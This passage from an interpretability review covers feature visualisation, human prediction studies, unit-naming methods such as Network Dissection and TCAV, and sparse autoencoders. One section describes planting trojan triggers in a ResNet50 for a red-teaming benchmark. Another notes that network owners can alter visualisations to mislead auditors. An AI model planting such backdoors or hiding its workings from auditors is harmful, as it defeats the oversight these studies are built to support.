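In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) match the synthetic image to real photographs instead of maximising an activation. They first collect reference images, which are random training images for a class or, for an inner unit, the image patches that activate it most. They then adjust the synthetic image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. This can reproduce background as well, since grass may activate many channels in photographs of birds. To keep background out of images for inner units, they weight each activation by its relevance to the target unit, which they calculate with an attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation.

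VITAL's images are easy to recognise. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, named the right class for 68 per cent of VITAL's images for one vision transformer, compared with 4 per cent of MACO's images and 65 per cent of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's images as a better match for class names and for photographs that activate a unit, and described the classes more accurately. However, VITAL builds its images from the statistics of such photographs, so the design partly explains the good match. Running VITAL on a network with random weights would help separate what the photographs contribute from what the network has learned.

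*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applies a single framework to convolutional networks and vision transformers, including their intermediate layers. The paper also uses the framework to generate adversarial examples, which illustrates how close that technique is to feature visualisation.

Some researchers dispute the existing feature visualisation methods for transformers. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) examined an earlier method and found that one of its steps adds so much noise that the process amounts to a random search. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible.

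Some researchers use photographs instead. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people labelled about 6,600 SAE features, the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, by looking at the images that activated them most. The transformer divides each image into a grid of patches, and marking the most active patch made the features much easier to interpret. One feature in the first layer responded to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner lined up with the grid.

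### Choosing between two photographs

Whether an image looks clear is a matter of opinion, but whether it helps someone predict a unit is measurable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first such test on units inside a network. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. To guide them, they were shown nine other images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, either synthetic images made with the 2017 method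 or real photographs.

The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 92 per cent with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline. With neither to guide them, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Participants were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more confident. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72 against 91 per cent. Experts did no better than lay people, and participants did not do significantly better on channels the researchers had picked for their clear images than on random ones.

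Photographs have an advantage as guides in this test because they may resemble the test photographs in ways unrelated to the unit. For the feather unit, a participant who sees nine birds can pick the photograph of a bird without knowing whether the unit responds to feathers or beaks. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to cover how units behave on natural images, which is what they tested. That is a fair defence of the task as a measure of prediction, but a high score doesn't show that participants identified the right property.

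### Covering part of a photograph

The next experiment, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), made it harder for participants to succeed by matching what the images depicted. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch covered the area where it reduced the activation most, and the other covered the area where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If the photograph shows a bird, both copies show the same bird, so knowing that the unit responds to bird pictures is not enough. Synthetic images should have an advantage in this task if they isolate the cause of a unit's response.

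Each group of 50 crowd workers saw either no guide or one kind of guide: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Two of the researchers also did the task as experts. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Guide | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67 | 69 |
| Photographs | 67 | 73 |
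| Mixture | 67 | 68 |
| Blurred photographs | 66 | 70 |
| None | 60 | 62 |

The paper's summary gives crowd workers' accuracy with synthetic images as 68 per cent. Either way, the gain over no guide was only 7 or 8 percentage points, and the other guides were about as helpful. Photographs had helped more than synthetic images in the earlier test, but here the two helped about equally. This result fits the suspicion that participants in the earlier test had partly been matching the images' subjects, but it doesn't support the claim that synthetic images are better at isolating causes.

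Simple rules that ignore the unit did almost as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was correct 63 per cent of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose patch covered the more uniform area. This also explains how people without a guide could beat chance.

People's accuracy varied widely between units. They did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but on most units they scored close to chance or just above it. The design of the task may partly explain these results. The patch was always a square of 90 by 90 pixels, which can't cover an irregular shape precisely, and people did better when the two patches differed more clearly in their effects.

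Fel and colleagues used the same kind of task to test MACO with 174 people, on the class scores of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People who saw MACO's images did significantly better than those who saw images from the 2017 method. The 2017 group did not do significantly better than people with no guide. The transformer was the hardest network to predict. A better constraint can therefore make synthetic images more useful, but no group in the study saw photographs, so it doesn't show whether MACO's images now help more than photographs do.

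### Larger networks and less extreme images

Larger networks might have clearer units because they have more units for the properties they store. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested this by repeating the two-photograph task on nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt with 89 million. For most networks, they chose 84 units at random, and they analysed 76,000 answers.

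None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were harder. With photographs as a guide, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. More training data did not raise their average accuracy. Synthetic images helped less than photographs for all seven networks on which the researchers tested them. People did clearly better with synthetic images from a ResNet trained to resist adversarial examples than with those from an ordinary ResNet, as one would expect if fine patterns are part of the problem, but photographs still helped more.

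Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tuned the procedure for each unit so that the synthetic images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Weak activation therefore can't explain why people found the synthetic images less useful.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks. Instead of the most extreme photographs, they used ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as a guide, and fell close to chance with synthetic images, which they tested only on the ordinary ResNet. Units that were easy to predict in the first version did not reliably stay easy in the harder one.

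This matters for any label based on a unit's most activating images. In the feather example, "feathers" might describe the few top images without explaining much about why the unit responds to thousands of others. The activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no sign that the top images belong to a separate group with a different cause.

Running experiments like these on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore introduces an automated score that estimates how easily people could predict a unit. The score needs no human answers and correlates well with existing human results. Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, a set of interactive charts, shows that it also reproduces the 2023 ranking of networks.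 The score can help researchers find promising units among thousands, but it doesn't label them or test whether a label is correct.

### Finding planted triggers

None of these experiments asked people to name the property that caused a response and then checked their answer against a known one. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, created known answers by planting 12 trojans in a ResNet50. A trojan is a hidden rule that links a trigger to a wrong output. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network classify the photograph as a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as jellybeans or wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network classify the image as a cicada.

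The researchers planted each pasted or style trigger by altering one in every 3,000 training images and changing its label. For the object triggers, they relabelled about one in every 1,500 images, choosing photographs that already contained the object. The pasted and style triggers worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time, and the object triggers worked 31 to 43 per cent of the time.

Casper and colleagues tested whether people could discover the triggers from synthetic images, without access to any photograph containing them. Synthetic images have an advantage here because dataset examples can help only if the dataset happens to include the trigger. The study compared seven existing methods. Four were versions of feature visualisation, which differed in how they represented the image and in whether they targeted the class score or inner units that raise it. The other three built patterns designed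 to cause the wrong answer.

The best existing method on average was one of the latter, robust feature-level adversaries. It searches among the outputs of an image generator for a patch that causes the chosen error in many different photographs. The generator acts as a learned prior, the kind of constraint that makes it hardest to tell what comes from the network being studied. The prior was less of a problem in this test, because a picture counted as useful only if it helped people find the trigger that the researchers had planted. Casper and colleagues judged that all the existing methods left much room for improvement, but these methods still achieved more than 16 saliency methods did, with less information. The saliency methods were given images that contained a pasted trigger, and most still struggled to mark it better than an edge detector.

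Networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so faults that arise by accident may be harder to find. The test also covers only the link between a trigger and a class, not what a unit inside the network represents. Still, it is more demanding than the prediction tasks, because someone who correctly identifies a fork as the trigger has named a property that changes the output.

Casper and colleagues started a competition based on the benchmark and added two methods of their own. One trains the generator to produce a range of adversarial patches. The other, SNAFUE, pastes natural images into photographs and looks for combinations that cause errors. They developed SNAFUE partly because a synthetic image that looks like a fork may affect the network through some hidden pattern rather than through its resemblance to a fork.

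## When does a feature visualisation misdescribe a unit?

People usually want to know what a unit responds to in ordinary images, but the image that activates it most strongly can look nothing like an ordinary image. The machine learning researcher Ferenc Huszár gives an extreme example in his blog post *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, written shortly after *Feature Visualization* appeared in 2017.

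### A grey square for noise

Suppose that a unit detects random noise, like the speckle on an old television without a signal. Each noise image has 10,000 pixels, which vary independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve. Suppose also that the unit's activation rises with how probable an image is under this rule. If x_i is the deviation of pixel i from mid-grey, measured in standard deviations, then

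log-probability = constant − ½ · Σ x_i²

In a typical noise image, the squared pixel values average 1 and add up to about 10,000. In a plain grey image they add up to 0, so the grey image scores about 5,000 higher. Gradient ascent would therefore turn the noise into plain grey. Mid-grey is the most likely value for each pixel, but 10,000 random pixels will almost never all be close to it.

Huszár points out that the most likely image can be the same grey square for speckled noise and for blotchy noise, in which neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. Two units that respond to different kinds of noise could then have identical visualisations.

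The example depends on how the unit detects noise. A unit that detected noise by its usual amount of contrast would respond most to noise itself. In a collection where every other image had more contrast than the noise, this unit and the one in the example would both respond most to the noise images, so we couldn't tell from their responses which one has the grey square as its visualisation.

Huszár warns against concluding that the photographs that activate a unit are misleading just because its synthetic images look different. A maximum, he argues, is a poor summary of what is typical. He adds that nobody has seen the likeliest natural image, so people might find it strange even if it were correct. However, photographs, including the one of the spoon, also supported the best-known correction in *Feature Visualization*, from "dog head" to "fur texture".

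### Do visualisations and photographs activate the same units?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for a similar mismatch in an unmodified InceptionV1. They studied the last-layer units that give the class scores, because researchers know what each one is supposed to detect. If a visualisation for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do, such as units for paws.

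They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each with the 2017 method. They also collected photographs of these classes, leaving out any that the network misclassified. For each layer, they used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how similar the activations for two images were. They worked with a sample because comparing every pair of photographs from different classes, for all 1,000 classes, would have taken about 1,800 years of computing.

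A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because even unrelated photographs activate some of the same units. Geirhos and colleagues therefore placed each result on a scale between two baselines:

normalised similarity = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Here s_vis is the similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same class, s_same that between photographs of the same class, and s_diff that between photographs of different classes. The value is 1 when visualisations resemble photographs of their class as closely as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 when the visualisations resemble them only as closely as photographs of other classes do.

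As a made-up example, suppose that in some layer two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.30, a cat and an aeroplane 0.20, and a cat visualisation and a cat photograph 0.21. The normalised value is only 0.1, even though 0.21 may look fairly close to 0.30. If the two baselines are almost equal, the formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies any noise, so the researchers left out the few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01. They also smoothed the results across neighbouring layers.

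The normalised similarity stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that photographs of a class resembled its visualisations about as little as they resembled photographs of flowers or pizzas. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern.

The rise near the end offers limited reassurance, because the method makes the class score as high as possible. The units that feed directly into the score therefore have to become active, whatever activates them. With the invented score from the previous section, p + 3q, a picture of fur and a picture of a checkerboard would activate different units in the early layers, but both would get a high score for "beagle". Geirhos and colleagues also caution that activations in late layers can be similar without having arisen in the same way.

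They conclude that the visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. The result supports that conclusion for this method and this network, although it comes from only ten classes. But the test compares how the network processes two images, not what a person would learn from them, so a visualisation can fail the test and still suggest a correct label. For example, a line drawing of a cat might activate the early layers differently from a photograph, but anyone who saw it would still name the right class.

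### Is unfamiliarity to blame?

A reviewer asked whether the visualisations had failed simply because they differ from the images the network was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues checked this by calculating new baselines from two other collections of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks are about 10 to 15 per cent less accurate on it. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes.

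Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same class in these collections activated the network in much more similar ways than visualisations and ImageNet photographs did. If unfamiliarity were enough to explain the failure, the two photographs should also have activated it in dissimilar ways. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that an ordinary shift in the data can't explain the result. Either unfamiliarity didn't contribute to the failure, or visualisations are much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

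The second possibility is plausible, since NINCO's images are photographs, with natural colours and one ordinary scene each. Drawings or collages of the ten classes would be a closer comparison. If they also scored near 0, the test would mostly detect that an image isn't a photograph. That would still be a reason for caution, because conclusions about photographs would rest on images that the network processes in an unusual way.

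### What passing the test would show

Geirhos and colleagues describe the test as necessary but not sufficient. It is necessary for a method meant to explain how a network processes photographs, because an image that reaches the same score through other units explains a different process. To show why it isn't sufficient, they imagine training data in which all cows stand on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A visualisation with realistic cows on grass would pass, since the network would process it like the photographs, but a viewer would probably wrongly label the unit "cow".

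Photographs that strongly activate a unit automatically pass a test of whether the network processes a picture like a natural image. They can still mislead, because the test doesn't show which part of the picture activates the unit. For example, photographs of birds might suggest that a unit responds to whole birds when it responds only to feathers.

Geirhos and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a new visualisation method to run their test. VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, ought to do well because it matches the activations of real photographs, which is close to what the test measures. A good score would show that VITAL had avoided the noisy patterns of older methods, but it would be weak evidence that the image isolates what the unit responds to. A better test would use a unit known to respond only to grass, and check whether VITAL's relevance weighting leaves out the cows that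 appear alongside grass in photographs.

### What the extremes leave open

A better search procedure might produce visualisations that pass the test, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what people could learn from a perfect one. In their theory, a unit is a function f that takes an image x and returns an activation f(x) between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation provides the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with the exact values of those activations. A person or program can then use any rule to predict f(x) for other images.

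A rule for predicting a unit's activation can ignore both pictures and predict the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every image. Its error is never more than half the range, because every activation lies between f_min and f_max. The main theorem is that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error, even for a unit in a trained neural network. Whatever the rule, for every unit there is another with exactly the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

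The two functions x^10 and x^(1/10) show why. Let x be the amount of fur in a picture, from 0 for none to 1 for a picture full of it. Both functions are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and both rise all the way, so their visualisations are identical. They differ greatly in between:

| Amount of fur | x^10 | x^(1/10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0000000001 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
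| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first unit barely responds unless fur fills the picture, while the second responds strongly to even a little. Someone who has seen only the extremes has to make the same prediction for both. At x = 0.5 the safest prediction is about 0.47, halfway between the two activations, and it is off by about 0.47 for each unit. If we replace 10 with larger and larger numbers, this error approaches 0.5, which is half the range.

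The proof uses two even simpler functions. The first stays at its minimum until halfway between the two extreme images, then rises linearly. The second rises linearly to its maximum by the halfway point, then stays there. At the halfway point, the first is therefore at its minimum and the second at its maximum. A sufficiently large ReLU network can compute both exactly.

Geirhos and colleagues also considered the easier question of whether an image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. At x = 0.5, x^10 is closer to the minimum and x^(1/10) is closer to the maximum, so knowing the extremes isn't enough to answer this question either. The table gives their results for units that the investigator already knows something about.

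| What is known about the unit | Can the extremes predict its activation? | Can they show whether it is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is made of straight pieces, as in a ReLU network | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards, like a bowl) | No | No |
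| It never changes faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is linear in several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

For convex units, the theorem guarantees an error of only a quarter of the range, so knowing that a unit is convex might help a little. A linear function of one input is a straight line, so two points determine it.

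### Fur, or the absence of metal?

Both units in the power example respond to fur, so the label "fur" would be roughly right for either. Linear units with two inputs show that the extremes can also leave the label open. Let a be the strength of fur in an image and b the strength of metal, both between 0 and 1:

f = 0.9·a + 0.1·(1 − b)

g = 0.1·a + 0.9·(1 − b)

Units f and g both reach their maximum of 1 on an image with fur and no metal, and their minimum of 0 on an image with metal and no fur. A viewer would probably call both fur detectors. On an image with both fur and metal, f gives 0.9 but g gives 0.1, because g mainly responds to the absence of metal.

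A constraint on the search would help in this case. Suppose the method subtracts a penalty of ½(a² + b²) from the activation before maximising. The best image for f then has fur at strength 0.9 and the best image for g has it at 0.1, with no metal in either, so the strength of the fur equals its weight in the unit. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point in general terms, noting that penalties could make linear units predictable. Constraints that make visualisations easier to look at can therefore also add information, but recovering the weights this way requires already knowing that the unit is linear.

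The lowest activation is also ambiguous for units that replace negative totals with zero, because an image gives 0 both when it contains nothing relevant and when strong evidence for the property is outweighed by evidence against it. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) studies images that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time, and splits each image into the exciting and inhibiting parts. The paper examines what keeps a unit silent because a supposed banana detector that also responds to duck bills "isn't much of a 'banana' feature at all". It also reports that superposition can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the network uses the inhibiting part to rule something out.

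### Worst cases and trained units

Like the theorems about attribution, these results concern the worst case. They prove that a misleading unit exists for every rule, but not that training often produces one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple enough for networks to learn in training. How often networks learn such units is an open question, and they expect that answering it will require a much better understanding of which functions training tends to produce.

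The theory also assumes that the investigator has less information than researchers usually do. The proof for trained networks uses training data chosen to make the misleading function the best solution, whereas someone who studies InceptionV1 knows that it was trained on ImageNet. In addition, the theory counts a rule as failing if it is badly wrong on a single image, even if that image would never occur as a photograph.

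The theorems are compatible with the experiments in the previous section, where people succeeded at choosing between extreme photographs. Geirhos and colleagues argue that an observer who does well on one unit must do badly on another possible unit with the same visualisation, and cannot know in advance which of the two it is. However, if training rarely produced the other unit, the observer would rarely do badly for this reason.

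The experiments suggest that the problem occurs in real networks as well as invented functions. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel replaced the most extreme photographs with slightly less extreme ones, the accuracy of people guided only by synthetic images fell close to chance. We would expect this kind of failure from the power example, because the extremes reveal little about the range between them.

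If the theory is relevant to real units, simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had human results. They started from photographs that strongly activated each unit, optimised them further, and measured how sharply the gradient changed direction between steps. People had tended to predict a unit better when its gradient turned less in the first few steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). But the distance of the whole path from a straight line had almost no correlation with people's success (0.02). The researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

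Feature visualisations of brain models can be checked against independent evidence from neuroscience. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to TRIBE v2, a network that predicts brain responses. For the fusiform face area, repeated runs consistently produced face-like images, which matches the region's known selectivity for faces. A visualisation can therefore point to the right category, although the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.

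However, the clearest face, with an eye, a brow, a nose and a mouth, did not come from the run with the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing representative images by looking at several runs instead of taking the highest activation. That works for illustrating a known result, but when nobody knows a region's role, the researcher would be choosing the image based on their own expectations. The paper also warns against inferring what a region "really encodes" from such extreme images.

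### Exploring and confirming

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploratory work, where researchers use it to form hypotheses, but advise against it for confirmatory work, where they use it as evidence that a hypothesis is true. A visualisation full of fur is a good reason to test whether a unit responds to fur, but citing it as proof would assume that the unit responds to ordinary images in the way the visualisation suggests.

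Using feature visualisations to confirm what a unit represents is especially risky when the person who supplies the network has something to hide. Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can alter its visualisations while barely changing its behaviour, so they consider the method unreliable for outside auditors such as regulators.

Geirhos and colleagues also recommend always combining visualisations with other methods, including dataset examples, as *Feature Visualization* had done. Adding the photographs that activate a unit most strongly helps to catch errors like the one in Huszár's example, where a grey square would look suspicious next to pictures of speckle. But these photographs also show only the unit's highest activations, and Geirhos and colleagues note that their theorems extend to them, because two functions can share their five or ten highest points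 and still differ greatly nearby. Photographs from the whole range of activations are more informative. For example, a few pictures with a moderate amount of fur would be enough to tell x^10 from x^(1/10).

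## Can a unit or feature be given a correct name?

Someone who looks at a feature visualisation or dataset examples still has to think of a name for the unit. Other methods produce a name, as a word, a logical formula or a sentence. Names are easier to test than pictures because they lead to definite predictions. If "fur" is the right name for a unit, the unit should be active on new pictures of fur and inactive on pictures without any.

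A wrong name can still pass such a test. The list of candidate names may not include the right one, the test images may not include the cases that would expose the mistake, or researchers may check only the unit's strongest activations.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared the units of image classifiers with labelled regions of photographs. They merged several image collections into one, Broden, which has labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so a program can look up which pixels belong to a cat. The researchers tested every unit against about 1,200 concepts.

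For each unit, Network Dissection finds the threshold that only the highest 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. It then enlarges the unit's activation grid to the size of the photograph and marks the pixels above the threshold as active. The score for a concept is the overlap between the active pixels and the concept's pixels, with both counts added up over the collection:

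overlap = (active pixels in the concept) / (pixels that are active, in the concept, or both)

Suppose a unit has 2,000 active pixels, dogs cover 3,000 pixels, and 1,000 pixels are both active and on dogs. Together, the active pixels and the dogs cover 2,000 + 3,000 − 1,000 = 4,000 pixels, so the overlap is 1,000/4,000 = 0.25. Half of the active pixels are on dogs, and they cover a third of the dogs' area.

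The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest overlap, if that overlap is above 0.04. In the example, 193 shared pixels would be enough. A unit could therefore get the name "dog" even if more than 90 per cent of its active pixels were outside the dog.

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), the philosopher of science Timo Freiesleben finds these scores unimpressive. He notes that even the best examples reach only about 0.3, and that in the network with the most matches only a small fraction of units pass the 0.04 threshold. The example units on Bau and colleagues' project website have overlaps from 0.087 to 0.293.

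The method's threshold explains some of this. With this threshold, each unit is active at only 0.5 per cent of positions, so a concept that covers 5 per cent of the pixels can't have an overlap above about 0.1, even if the unit is active only on that concept. A low overlap may mean that the unit responds to the wrong things or to only part of the right ones. Bau and colleagues used the threshold to compare networks, and report that other thresholds leave the networks in the same order. That is a good reason to use the threshold for rankings, but it doesn't show that any particular unit's name is correct.

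Crowd workers also judged the names. For each unit of AlexNet, an older classifier, they saw the most active regions of 15 images and decided whether a phrase described most of them. For units in the last convolutional layer that people could name consistently, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the automatic names and 91 per cent of names written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic names and 82 per cent of those written by people. Broden has too few colours and textures to describe many of the early units, and the method can only assign names from its list. It named one unit "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal lines".

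The best evidence that the names reflect something about the units comes from a comparison with random mixtures. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of a layer with 256 units, which replaced each unit with a random mixture of all of them but lost no information. The number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80 per cent. If the matches had come only from the long list of concepts, the mixtures should have matched about as many as the original units.

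Overlap alone supports only the claim that a unit carries information about a concept. It doesn't show whether the network uses the unit. According to Freiesleben, a follow-up study by the same group found that removing units reduced performance on the relevant class by about 8 per cent on average, and by 50 per cent in one extreme case. He takes the small average as evidence that the units don't represent the concepts. But he also reports that up to 37 units of one network matched "airplane". If 36 others carry the same information, removing one should make little difference. Removing all 37 at once would be a better test, although Freiesleben expects that even this would reduce performance only slightly.

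### Logical combinations

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the method from single concepts to formulas with AND, OR and NOT. They studied 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes. Their program starts with single concepts, adds another in every possible way, and keeps the ten formulas with the highest overlap. It repeats this up to a maximum formula length.

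For one unit, the best single concept on the list was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. The best formula with ten concepts, which included baseball fields, tennis courts, volleyball courts and pitches but excluded football fields and railings, had an overlap of 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports fields in general, so the name "bullring" would have misled anyone who took it literally.

The average overlap across all units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. Some increase was inevitable, because a longer formula can always fit at least as well as a shorter one. A long formula also has the same defect as the label "cat face, cat leg or car front", because enough alternatives joined by OR can cover almost any response.

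Mu and Andreas therefore read the formulas for 128 random units and judged whether the parts belonged together. They found a meaningful combination in 69 per cent and at least some unrelated concepts in the other 31 per cent, which they classed as polysemantic. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which they interpreted as vertical rails, a concept that isn't in Broden. That interpretation is plausible, but it came from the researchers, not the search, so it needs its own test, for example with pictures of fences.

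They applied the same method to a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Many units followed simple rules about words. One was active when "man" appeared in the first sentence but not in the second, and it pushed the network towards "contradiction".

When units with well-fitting formulas were active, the scene network was more accurate (a correlation of 0.31), but the sentence network was less accurate (−0.60). Judging whether one sentence follows from another takes more than spotting words, so a unit with a simple, accurate name was probably a shortcut. Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to construct inputs that changed the networks' answers in predictable ways. This is stronger evidence than overlap because it tests whether the names can be used to predict what happens on altered inputs.

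### Concepts chosen in advance

Researchers can start with a concept and look for it in a whole layer. In 2018, Kim and colleagues introduced a method for this called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). As Freiesleben describes it, the user collects images that show the concept, such as stripes, and images that don't. They then record the layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to separate them. The concept vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

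TCAV then measures how a class score f would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

sensitivity = Σ_j v_j · ∂f/∂a_j

where a_j is the activation of unit j. For example, if a layer has two units, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient of the "zebra" score is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the activations towards "stripes" would therefore raise the "zebra" score.

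Kim and colleagues found that one classifier relied on colours such as red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women. These findings go further than a probe's because the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to changes along the concept's direction.

TCAV's weak point is that the name of the direction depends entirely on the user's images. Freiesleben imagines a collection in which basketballs are the only orange objects. The vector might then stand for "orange", and the user would wrongly conclude that the network relies on basketballs. Adding oranges to one set and basketballs of other colours to the other would separate the two explanations, but only a user who had thought of the problem would do this. A linear classifier can also find some boundary between two random sets of photographs, so a sensitivity means little until the user has compared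 it with the sensitivities for random sets. TCAV also can't discover a concept that nobody has thought to test.

### Descriptions written by language models

Language models can propose names without choosing from a fixed list. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) traces the standard procedure to Bills and colleagues (2023). A program collects passages of text that activate a unit, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common. A model given only this description then predicts the unit's activation on each word of other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

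Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so in 2024 Paulo and colleagues replaced it with simpler tasks. In "detection", the model predicts which passages activate the unit. In "fuzzing", it is given passages with some words marked and predicts whether the marked words are the ones that activate the unit.

A description can get a high score and still be too broad. Suppose a unit responds only to text about beagles, but its description is "dogs". In a typical test, half of the passages activate the unit and the other half are random. All the activating passages mention a dog and almost none of the random ones do, so "dogs" correctly predicts the unit's response to nearly every passage. Passages about poodles would reveal the mistake, but a random sample will rarely include any.

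The mix of passages also determines what a good score is. For each description, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used four passages chosen for their activation and ten random ones. If none of the random passages activated the unit, a model that always answered "no" would be right 71 per cent of the time.

A description based only on the strongest activations can also depend on which collection of texts was used. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated single neurons in the language model BERT. A neuron's top sentences from one collection often seemed to share a clear theme, but its top sentences from another collection suggested a different one. Each theme fit the top sentences of one collection but did not work as a general name for the neuron. Some newer tests therefore include passages with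 weaker activations.

### From units to sparse autoencoders

None of these methods can find a single correct name for a polysemantic unit, because there isn't one. If a network stores properties as directions across many units, researchers need to find those directions before they can name them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this by learning to rewrite a layer's activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

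x ≈ z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_m·d_m

The encoder, one part of the SAE, calculates the strengths z. The decoder stores the directions d and adds them up. In the original design, training minimises

(error in reconstructing x)² + λ · (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_m)

so the SAE has to reproduce the activations while keeping the total strength low, which leaves most strengths at zero. Newer designs limit the number of active features directly. The number of features, m, is usually much larger than the number of units.

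Suppose a layer with two units stores three properties: dogs in the direction (1, 0), cars in (0, 1) and trees in (0.71, 0.71). The first unit responds to both dogs and trees, so neither "dog" nor "tree" is a correct name for it. If the activations are (0.71, 0.71), a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that has learned these directions can represent them as 1 × tree, with a total strength of 1, or as 0.71 × dog + 0.71 × car, with a total of 1.42. Training favours "tree" because its total is lower.

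This choice is only as reliable as the assumption that few properties are present at once. A photograph with a small dog and a small car would produce the same activations, and the SAE would reproduce them perfectly, but its tree feature would be active.

SAEs became popular because their features are often easier to describe than units. Karvonen and colleagues found that descriptions of SAE features predicted activations much better than descriptions of single neurons. Researchers have trained SAEs on large language models such as Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2. These SAEs have far too many features for people to name by hand, so language models usually write the labels, as Heap and colleagues note. The main evidence for a label like this is therefore its score for predicting activations.

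SAEs also have their own labelling problem, called feature absorption. If an SAE has one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal", a text about pigs should activate both. But training favours using the "pig" feature alone and letting the other stand for "mammal except pig". Karvonen and colleagues give an example from spelling, in which a feature for words that start with S may be active on 95 per cent of them but fail on an arbitrary 5 per cent. The label "starts with S" would score well, but someone who used the feature to find all such words would miss some without knowing which.

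When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, interpretability scores generally rose because the labels better predicted when features were active. However, absorption got worse for most designs, so more features had gaps in their activity that their labels didn't explain.

### Features of random networks

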